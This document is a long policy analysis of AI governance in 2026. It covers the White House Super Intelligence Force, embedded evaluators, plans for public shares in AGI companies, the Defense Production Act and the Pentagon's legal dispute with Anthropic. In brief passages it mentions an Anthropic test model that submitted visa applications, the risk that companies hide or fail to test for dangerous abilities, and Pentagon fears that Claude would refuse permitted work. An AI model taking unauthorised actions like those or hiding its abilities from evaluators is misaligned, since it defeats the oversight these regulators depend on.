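Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, has suggested a partial remedy in which auditors would report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance and take enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies," he said. The government would need its own technical staff to make this oversight credible.

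Embedded evaluators work inside a company while it trains and tests a model, so they would see more of the process than ordinary outside testers, who receive a nearly finished model, often shortly before launch. In the example of the disputed training run, an embedded evaluator might hear the researchers' objections before the run begins. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators in September, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

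The usefulness of these evaluators will depend on what the companies let them see and report. An evaluator who sees only test results prepared by the developer knows little more than an outsider. One who can read training logs, test the model before its safeguards are added and talk privately to staff could find problems that management had missed or played down. The evaluator also needs to be free to report those problems to someone outside the company. Under a voluntary promise, the company decides how much of this to allow and can withdraw it later. In December 2026, it was unclear how much access either company had granted or how far the work had progressed.

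METR and Redwood Research found serious weaknesses in OpenAI's systems but had not verified the fixes when they described their findings in October. A regulator that relied on embedded evaluators would want them to return and check that the fixes worked.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

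Trump's Super Intelligence Force has to review the risks of AI and how companies report hacks, breaches and other incidents. It must then recommend how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Its report should also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. Under its reported charter, the Force is to consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

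Such a duty would strengthen the first of the four steps, learning. The Force seems less likely to recommend a power to stop development. Before his appointment, Clayton rejected a pause and said existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He compared his approach with the government's approach to aviation, which promoted both the industry and its safety. But American aviation regulators certify aircraft and can ground them, which is much more than the June order or the Accord allows.

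*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started the 120-day period for its report. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027, or 1 February if the period began with Trump's announcement. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that the Force can extend its work or hand it to an agency, so the report may come later.

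At its first meeting, the Super Intelligence Force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of models. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about problems, and Clayton will help run a working group on the Accord.

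The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Stan reports that the Force's leaders warned companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. The leaders didn't say what the penalty would be.

The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on 5 November. It will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It will also take over from an earlier unit that the administration set up to challenge state AI laws in court. The federal government could therefore weaken California's and New York's rules before it has replaced them.

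### The case for regulated private development

Companies employ most of the people who know how to build and test frontier models, and they can change a safeguard overnight. Legislation is slower. New York's RAISE Act takes effect some eighteen months after the legislature passed it in June 2025. It therefore makes sense for a regulator to say what a developer must achieve and let its engineers work out how. This approach fails if the regulator knows too little to recognise a bad solution, but judging a safety test takes far fewer people than building a model.

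Private ownership also keeps the developer separate from the government. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and weapons because it was an independent company with other customers. The head of a government laboratory who refused the same terms could be fired. Courts and rival companies also check both the government and the developer.

A government that can't give a company orders can still threaten its business, so the separation between them is less secure than it looks. The separation still has some value, because Anthropic has been able to fight the supply-chain label in federal court and the public knows about the dispute.

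### Will the industry capture its regulators?

A captured regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. The clearest evidence of influence on AI policy comes from May 2026, when Trump was about to sign a nearly identical version of the June order that allowed 90 days for review. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks, who argued that such a long review would slow American companies in their competition with China. The final order allowed 30 days.

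Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed that order, according to Fortune (2026). Sacks has since become an external participant in the Force, and he co-chairs the council of science advisers that will write its study of AI risks. Officials quoted in the Wall Street Journal expect the Force to rely mainly on industry to manage risk, Hindustan Times reports. It may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

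None of this proves that the industry has captured the government. Trump may have found the argument about China convincing on its merits, and officials who never spoke to developers would write poor rules. The export controls on Anthropic are also hard to explain if the industry always gets its way. They fit better with a government that is close to some companies and hostile to others, which would be a separate problem.

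The best protection is to have several regulators. A company that persuades the White House to shorten a review still has to deal with regulators in the EU, California and New York, and the European Commission can restrict a model regardless of the US government's view. That is a good reason for Congress not to override state laws until it has passed a federal law at least as strong. Public ownership wouldn't remove the problem either, since a government project would need advice from many of the same experts.

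### Can a regulator rely on what companies tell it?

Most of what governments know about frontier models comes from the companies that build them. The Force's warning about late notification reflects this, because officials can't respond to an incident nobody has reported. A developer can also mislead a regulator without lying, by testing for the wrong thing or stopping before it finds anything.

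Regulators in other industries also rely on evidence produced by the companies they oversee. Drug companies run the trials of their own medicines, for example, but the regulator can inspect the sites and examine the data. The Commission's power to test models is a step toward similar checks on AI developers, and the whistleblowers SB 53 protects provide a source of information that management doesn't control. These measures work best together because a whistleblower can tell the Commission or an auditor where to look, and a test can show whether the whistleblower is right.

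Independent tests can understate what a model can do, so even a regulator with full access might miss a dangerous ability that the company also missed. Better access would make it less likely that a developer conceals a problem, but there would still be a risk that nobody understands the model.

### Are voluntary promises worth anything?

A company can abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Representative Lori Trahan criticised the Super Intelligence Force on similar grounds, saying it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, according to Hindustan Times.

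Public promises can still have legal effects. If a company advertised independent audits that never took place, the Federal Trade Commission could accuse it of deceiving customers. If most of the industry adopted a safeguard and one company left it out, a court might treat the omission as evidence of negligence. But these remedies usually come after the harm, and a company can avoid a charge of deception by promising less.

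The Accord may also become the basis for a law. Its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, The Western Journal reports. All six have already said they will carry out the audits, so they would find it awkward to argue that a law requiring them was too great a burden. Codifying the Accord would still leave the decision to stop with each company's board. Congress has begun to consider that decision in two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress describes as early attempts to address some of these problems.

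## Should the public own shares in AGI companies?

Shareholders normally get part of a company's profits and a vote on who runs it. Proposals for public ownership of AGI developers differ over which of these the public should get, and over who counts as the public. Bostrom would let investors everywhere buy shares. Several American proposals from 2026 would instead give shares to the US government or to a fund that pays American citizens.

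### Open global investment

Under Bostrom's open global investment (OGI) model, governments would set rules for the companies that build AGI and promise not to seize those companies. In his fullest example, a listed American company sells shares to individuals, pension funds and states' sovereign wealth funds. Rival governments could also buy shares, with each country limited to perhaps 20%. Ideally, nonprofits that serve humanity as a whole would own a significant portion.

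The company could issue several classes of share. Anyone could buy class A shares, which would have one vote each. Class B shares would have ten votes and class C shares 1,000, and the company could reserve both for citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI. Founders and other key parties might get the class C shares. Bostrom's numbers are only illustrative, and he would prefer to spread both profits and votes among many people. But if the company issued ten class C shares and 990 class A shares, the class C shares would carry 91% of the votes and only 1% of the profits.

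The company's board would meet more often than most and have its own resources for internal oversight. The host government would keep its usual power to regulate.

The government would give up the option of taking the company over, which Bostrom expects to be a strong temptation. Defence contractors protect themselves partly by spreading factories across important political districts, but an AGI company might employ few people, make enormous profits and get the blame for job losses. He suggests public pledges, laws and treaties ruling out both nationalisation and special punitive taxes. The company could also keep data centres and intellectual property in several countries, so that no single government could seize everything.

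Some of these protections would make the company harder to regulate as well as harder to confiscate. If an American company kept copies of its model in four countries, an American order to stop using the model might reach only some of the copies. Each copy would also give thieves another target. Bostrom would disperse the data centres only as far as security allows, which might not be very far.

The proposal comes in a one-company version, OGI-1, and a many-company version, OGI-N. In OGI-1, governments help a single developer get far ahead by subsidising it, letting it buy its competitors and restricting their access to chips. OGI-N leaves out this help and looks much more like the industry today. Shareholders' votes would have less effect in OGI-N, because a company that turned down a harmful but profitable product might leave the sale to a rival. Bostrom doesn't choose between the versions.

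### Why use shares?

Bostrom gives three reasons for favoring OGI. Property law is old and well tested, so it may withstand pressure better than an institution invented for AGI. Foreign governments and wealthy individuals who own part of a project have less reason to sabotage it or race against it. OGI could also start at once, because it needs no treaty and little public money, and the people who already run and fund AI companies could accept it.

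The listings of SpaceX and Anthropic in 2026 support the claim about feasibility, but the easy parts of OGI are mostly the parts that already exist. Selling a fifth of an American AGI company to China would be harder, since the United States can block foreign investments or strip foreign investors of votes and information. Bostrom accepts that countries under sanctions might need special waivers. Giving rivals a stake, the part of his proposal that would change the most, may therefore need the kind of diplomacy he hoped to avoid.

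Property law may also protect AI companies less than it seems to. Congress can promise not to confiscate an AI company, but a later Congress can repeal that promise. In 2026, a year after Bostrom published his paper, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of America's largest AI companies.

### The inequality comparison

Bostrom challenges the common assumption that a government project would be fairer than a company, arguing that an American project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares government and company projects using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything).

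The Gini coefficient is calculated by ranking everyone in the world from the smallest holding to the largest and plotting the share of the total that the bottom 10% own, then the bottom 20%, and so on. If B is the area under this curve, the coefficient is 1 − 2B. If every American owned an equal part of a national AGI project and nobody else owned any, the curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rise in a straight line to 1. The area under it would be a triangle, ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021, so the Gini coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

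There is no standard Gini coefficient for share ownership worldwide, so Bostrom starts from the one for global wealth, about 0.89, and adjusts it upwards because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own about 35% of all wealth but 54% of listed shares. His estimate is 0.90 to 0.92, which makes OGI somewhat more equal than the national project.

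The difference is modest. If 9% of people owned everything equally and the rest owned nothing, the Gini coefficient would be 0.91, so by this measure OGI is like widening ownership from 4.2% of the world's people to 9%.

A fairly small payment to everyone could cancel out this difference. If a project divides a fraction t of its profits equally among all the people in the world, the coefficient for profits falls from G to (1 − t)G. An American project that shared 5% of its profits this way would lower its coefficient from 0.96 to 0.91, matching OGI. If OGI companies shared 10%, their coefficient would fall from 0.91 to 0.82, a bigger change than switching from one model to the other. But nothing would force an American government to share that much, and Bostrom's point about who gets a say would still apply.

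Bostrom thinks taxes would widen OGI's advantage, because many governments would tax their residents' dividends and spend the money on people who own no shares. But he notes that tax on the company itself would go mainly to the country where it is incorporated.

#### People with no savings

A single coefficient may not show who gains and who loses. An American with no savings would own an equal share of the national project but nothing under OGI, while a farm labourer in a poor country would probably own nothing under either.

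Bostrom replies that the realistic alternatives, a national project or a privately held company, would give that labourer no more. He adds that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them and let those people decide how to vote the shares. This would work best for countries that already have money to invest. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 1% of the company would cost $8.5 billion, which few low-income countries could spare.

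#### Who votes the shares?

The estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 is for share ownership, and voting power can be much more concentrated. Most people who invest through a fund leave the voting to its manager. Bostrom reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about 25% of the votes in the companies of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. He compares this with voters delegating decisions to elected politicians. The comparison makes the funds seem more democratic than they are, because each citizen gets one vote and can help remove a bad politician, while an investor's influence depends on wealth and the usual remedy is to move the money elsewhere.

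Founders' shares matter even more. Anthropic's founders cast 50.1% of the general shareholder votes. If the rest of the world held the other 49.9%, distributed as Bostrom estimates, the Gini coefficient for votes would be about 0.96, the same as for his national project. If a founder held 85% of the votes, as Musk did at SpaceX before its listing, it would be about 0.99. Even these figures understate the inequality, because someone with a reliable majority wins every vote.

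The figure for the national project is also generous, because it assumes that all Americans would have equal influence over the project, which Bostrom calls optimistic. His comparison is most convincing as a warning against assuming that a government-owned project is democratic. It gives much less support to OGI as companies practise it now, where the public holds shares but the founders keep control.

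### The American proposals of 2026

Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales, according to *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026). Companies that run both AI and other businesses would have to split them, so that the public got its share of the AI business.

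A seven-person commission would vote the shares, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders wants the public to profit from AI and also be able to "slow it down." With half the votes, the commission could block a proposal put to shareholders. But at a company whose founders have extra votes, its power would depend on which class of stock it received.

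Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that an annual dividend of 5% would pay every American more than $1,000. That implies AI businesses worth about $14 trillion, more than 16 times OpenAI's March valuation, so the tax would have to reach far beyond the best-known start-ups. The dividend would cost $350 billion a year. If company dividends didn't cover this and the fund had to sell 5% of its shares each year to make up the difference, its stake would shrink from 50% to about 30% in ten years, reducing the public's voting power.

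OpenAI's idea is much smaller. In April it called for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that by July OpenAI executives had suggested that the leading American AI companies each put 5% of their stock into a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's 5% would have been worth about $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of some 340 million Americans. A 5% dividend would pay each of them about $6 a year.

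The Trump administration has been receptive. According to *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026), Altman first raised the subject with the president in 2025, and officials later held preliminary talks with AI companies about voluntary gifts of stock. Anthropic was reportedly not involved. Trump told reporters in June that his team would "look into" giving the public an ownership stake. Asked about the overlap with Sanders, he said the economic views of his own voters and the senator's "aren't that far apart", Buntz reports.

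| Plan | Who would own the shares | Who would vote them | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Investors around the world | The investors, with more votes for some classes of share | Partly in place through stock-market listings, but founders keep control |
| Sanders's bill | A US fund, with 50% of each large AI company | A seven-member commission | Introduced in June, not passed |
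| OpenAI's suggestion | A US fund, with 5% of each leading developer | Not settled | Discussed, with no deal announced |
| A stake like the one in Intel | The US government, with about 10% | The government has no board seat or governance rights | In force at Intel since August 2025 |

None of the proposals for AI developers had become law or a signed deal by early December 2026. In late November, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) still described OpenAI's 5% only as something Altman had discussed in July. Mollenkamp thought Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass under Republicans. Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections, but the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it before then. A new version would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

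The administration has gone further with other companies. By December it had taken stakes in 41 businesses, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. These deals went ahead without approval from Congress, and the new Democratic majority is likely to investigate them. Trump was also considering a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but hadn't raised it with the company.

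The deals show that a government can get either money or control without getting the other. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* reports that the U.S. government's Intel stake is passive, without even a right to extra information. The stake had an unrealized gain of $27 billion by April, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. Straight Arrow News' *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* explains that the government has no equity in U.S. Steel but holds a "golden share", which lets it veto decisions such as plant closures.

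### Can a shareholder be a fair regulator?

Suppose the US government had owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic in June 2026, when it used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. The order would have helped a company the government partly owned. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, told CBS News that the trouble begins when the "referee now has a personal stake in the teams". Even if officials had acted purely for security reasons, Anthropic would have had good grounds to doubt it, and a court would have found it hard to determine their motive.

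If every developer contributed the same percentage, as OpenAI suggested, the government would have less reason to favour one of them, but more reason to favour them all over newcomers and anyone who wanted the whole industry to slow down.

A small stake may not change the government's financial incentives much. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it gains when any profitable AI company grows, and owning 5% of one company adds little to that. Sanders's fund would be large enough to change those incentives. If a safety rule lowered share prices by 10%, the fund would lose $700 billion, or two years of payments to the public. Officials would see the loss within hours, but they might never know if the rule had prevented an accident.

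The government also buys from AI companies, so it could steer contracts towards one in which it owns shares, or keep buying from that company after a better product came along. It might also rescue the company if it were failing. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* compares this danger with the 2008 financial crisis, when governments were too entangled with failing firms to let them collapse. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses under his bill. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, but voters who had come to rely on a $1,000 cheque would probably still want a rescue.

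Chip exports already involve a mild version of the conflict. Since January 2026 the United States has taken a share of the proceeds when it approves certain sales of AI chips to China, so the Treasury earns more when officials approve more sales. Owning part of Nvidia would complicate those decisions further, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) points out.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes a separate fund as the remedy. The fund would hold the shares at arm's length from any ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI, and its votes would be capped or suspended. It would either take no board seats or fill them with independent people with a narrow financial brief. Companies would get no exemption from antitrust or liability law, no guaranteed contracts and no automatic rescue. The Intel stake meets some of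 these conditions but does not meet the first, because the Commerce Department, which funded it, also controls chip exports.

Kalash's fund would remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, because officials who decide whether to delay a model wouldn't manage the shares or be able to reward the company through them. But those officials would still face pressure from politicians whose voters get the dividends. Kalash also expects companies to see a small public stake as political insurance that might cost them less than strict regulation or a break-up, which is a reason to be suspicious when a company offers one.

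A passive fund without votes would also give up most of what Sanders wants, because he is asking for votes so that the public can block dangerous decisions. It would change who owns the company but not who makes its decisions, who can stop its work or who can see what happens inside it.

A golden share might suit AGI better than either plan if its only power were to halt a training run or a release. The government could then intervene without gaining from a higher share price. But a law could give the government the same power over every developer, including those that refused to issue such a share, so ownership seems an indirect way to get that power.

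### Would foreign customers trust a partly American-owned company?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks government ownership would ruin American companies abroad. "Nobody is going to trust an American AI company" with the US government among its owners, he wrote, according to Buntz. He compared this to how America distrusts Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker.

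Marcus is right that ownership sends a signal, but foreign customers already had reason to worry, because Washington restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June without owning any part of either company. A passive 5% stake wouldn't give the government any new power to read a foreign customer's data or shut off the service. A commission with half the votes might, or customers might reasonably fear it would. Marcus's objection is therefore much stronger against Sanders's bill than against OpenAI's suggestion.

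Foreign customers may not find many purely private alternatives either. Kalash cites reports that India could take a small stake in Sarvam AI, one of its leading AI companies, in return for public support. Gulf states are building AI with sovereign wealth. A European buyer might still prefer Mistral, as the start-up founder Simon Koser suggested to Buntz, but for national security reasons that would apply even if the American companies stayed private.

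Foreign investors would have a more direct complaint about Sanders's plan. An overseas pension fund that owned 2% of an AI company would end up with about 1%, and the other half of its stake would go to Americans. That is close to the confiscation Bostrom's safeguards are meant to prevent. The Center Square quotes analysts who say the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push work offshore. Calling the tax "one-time" might not reassure investors much, since the government could impose it again.

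### Does wider ownership slow the race?

In principle, a rival that owns part of the leading company loses less by coming second. The 2013 race model gives a rough idea of how much this might help. With two teams, a capability gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the risk of disaster was 80%. If the rival owned 20% of the leader and cared only about money, its enmity would fall to 0.8, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.25, and the risk would fall to 75%. The rival would need to own 80% of the leader to bring the risk to zero.

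States also care about military power, which a dividend can't replace. China would have little use for its shares in an American AGI company if Washington refused to sell it the product. Bostrom concedes that shares are "certainly not enough" at present to make America's rivals give up their own projects. He thinks shares might reduce the urgency or scale of those projects, and might be enough if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous.

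Investors who own a little of every developer can be more patient, because they don't mind much which company wins and an accident at any of them could hurt their whole portfolio. If they had enough votes, they could support directors who refused to cut safety just to overtake a competitor. But they would still want the industry to make money soon, and share prices reflect little of the harm to people who are neither customers nor able to sue.

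The more immediate effect of selling shares is to give companies more money. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised about $156 billion in their 2026 listings, and frontier developers spend much of any new money on compute. Every new shareholder may also lose money if AI development is paused. Bostrom wants powerful investors with a stake in the company to defend it against confiscation, but they could also use their influence to oppose a safety law that threatened their returns.

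So wider ownership probably won't slow development by itself, and it could easily speed it up. It would be more likely to slow development if the new owners could outvote the founders and had interests to protect other than their dividends. Of these plans, Sanders's commission comes closest to meeting those conditions, but it would answer to the same public that received the $1,000 cheques.

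## Should a government build AGI itself?

A government that owns part of an AI company may still have no say in what the company builds. To have a say, it could develop AGI itself, take over the existing developers or give them orders they can't refuse. In February 2026 the US government threatened to give Anthropic such an order, and the courts were still dealing with the consequences in November.

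### Four ways for a state to take charge

A state laboratory hires its own researchers and owns the model weights from the start. *Charting a New Course* (Leader, 2023) proposed such a laboratory for the United States, a National AGI Development Agency that a special tax on technology companies might help to fund. The closest existing programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered the Energy Department to set up in November 2025. It trains AI models for scientific research and doesn't aim at AGI.

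Outright nationalisation would turn an existing developer into public property. A US president probably couldn't do this alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills without Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. At its March 2026 valuation, OpenAI alone would cost almost as much as a year of American defence spending.

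In a public-private partnership, the government pays and sets the goal, while companies do the work and keep what they own. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines, paid several drug companies at once and ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. *Memos to the President*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank on technology and security, recommends using Warp Speed's command structure for AGI, with a general running a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington.

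Under soft nationalisation the company also stays private, but officials make the important decisions and, unlike in a partnership, the company cannot refuse to follow them.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The most likely legal route to soft nationalisation in the United States is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to let the president direct industry during the Korean War. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to make the Act a general tool of economic intervention.

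*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Act's powers range from mild to severe. The government can demand information, and President Biden used this power to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. It can require a company to fill a defence order before its other orders, which agencies do routinely. It can also make a company accept a contract, and it can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president thinks national defence requires. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when officials rationed copper and aluminium between military and civilian factories.

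Together these powers could let the government create a national AGI project without buying a share in any company. Officials could order one developer to accept a defence contract, put that contract ahead of its commercial work, and allocate other companies' data centres to the project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that taking this compute might effectively ban frontier training anywhere else. She adds that people dispute whether a president could do this, especially without Congress or the courts.

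Rozenshtein thinks a court would ask whether the government wanted an existing product or a new one. If officials demanded the same Claude model without Anthropic's contractual limits on its use, they could argue that they were only changing the terms of sale. Anthropic could answer that it doesn't sell Claude without those limits to anyone. Rozenshtein finds both arguments respectable but thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

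An order to retrain Claude to remove its built-in restrictions would be harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and federal rules normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could also argue that the order forced it to express values it rejects, a free-speech question the courts haven't settled. In a similar dispute in 2016, a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, although the FBI was relying on a weaker law.

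Because disobeying such an order is a crime, a company that wanted to challenge it would probably have to obey it first and then ask a court to suspend it. In September 2026 Trump said that existing laws, including the Act, already gave him enough power to deal with threats from AI. Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that nobody had tried the Act on a frontier model and that it was due to expire in December.

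### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated what AI could do with surveillance data when they wrote the existing laws.

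On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government business, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

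Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists these events as undisputed facts.

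Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon was relying on two different supply-chain laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin sided with the company on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In her full judgment on 27 August, she found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and misapplied the supply-chain law. Officials' only written justification was a four-page memo, and the Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating with Anthropic for a contract after blacklisting it.

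The appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way under the other law. In April it declined to suspend the designation during a military conflict, and on 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract. The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions but held that this law didn't require a bad motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law was never meant for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation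 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. In October the company asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

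Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a reasonable argument for the Pentagon's side, objecting that armed forces can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier. Amodei had offered to make the switch easy, and Judge Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to make it. But the argument doesn't explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

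The Pentagon's attempt to take control failed. It didn't get an unrestricted Claude, and it chose the blacklist over the Defense Production Act. But a threat can also influence companies that never receive an order. Rozenshtein noted in February that other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work, so the government may have gained more influence over Anthropic's competitors than over Anthropic.

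### The case for a government project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems at least as good as people at every kind of cognitive task. It wanted long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority for their supplies under the Defense Production Act's ordering system. The program would have been a partnership between government and companies, with some compulsion, rather than a state laboratory.

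The Commission argued that AGI would bring a great strategic advantage and that China might get it first. That supports a government project only if the government would be faster than the companies or better at securing what it built. The companies have since shown that they can move very fast without a national programme.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 the US government would be considering whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project. He thought superintelligence would decide wars, so it should be under a military chain of command, subject to courts and elections, rather than under a start-up's chief executive. He also argued that only the state could protect the weights from foreign spies, and that a single project with a secure lead could use some of that lead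 to work on safety at the most dangerous moment, while companies in a close race could not. He didn't think this required formal nationalisation, and expected companies to work with the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

Aschenbrenner's point about safety is the most valuable one, and it fits the race models, where a wider gap lets the leader be more careful. But the leader might not use the gap that way. A project that its founders justified as a race against China would be under political pressure to use its lead for something else.

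The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants nationalisation for nearly opposite reasons. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that if the industry's leaders really have a technology that they compare to the atomic bomb, a few billionaires shouldn't own it, and if they are exaggerating to attract investors, they can't be trusted either. The public can't see inside the companies to find out which is true. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* argues that only the state is powerful enough to match the owners.

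Ackerman (2026) argues in a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, that the owners should get no compensation and that the government could use the Defense Production Act for the takeover. The law makes this very difficult. The Act's original power to requisition property lapsed in 1953, and even if Congress revived that power, the Constitution would still require compensation. Officials could use the Act to take over much of a company's work, but not to seize its shares for free.

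Ackerman fears that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, but nationalisation would give control of it to the same executive branch that wanted to use Claude without a ban on mass surveillance. He answers that the people must be sovereign over the industry. That would require new limits on the government as well as a transfer of ownership, and if a president wanted the technology for himself, the limits would be harder to win than the transfer.

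In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) make a more conditional proposal. They argue that both companies began as alternatives to corporate AI but gave in to the same incentives. If the government waited for investors to lose faith, it could buy the companies for much less, and it would be rescuing research it wanted to keep rather than breaking up a thriving business. Investors are nowhere near rejecting Anthropic, which listed successfully in November.

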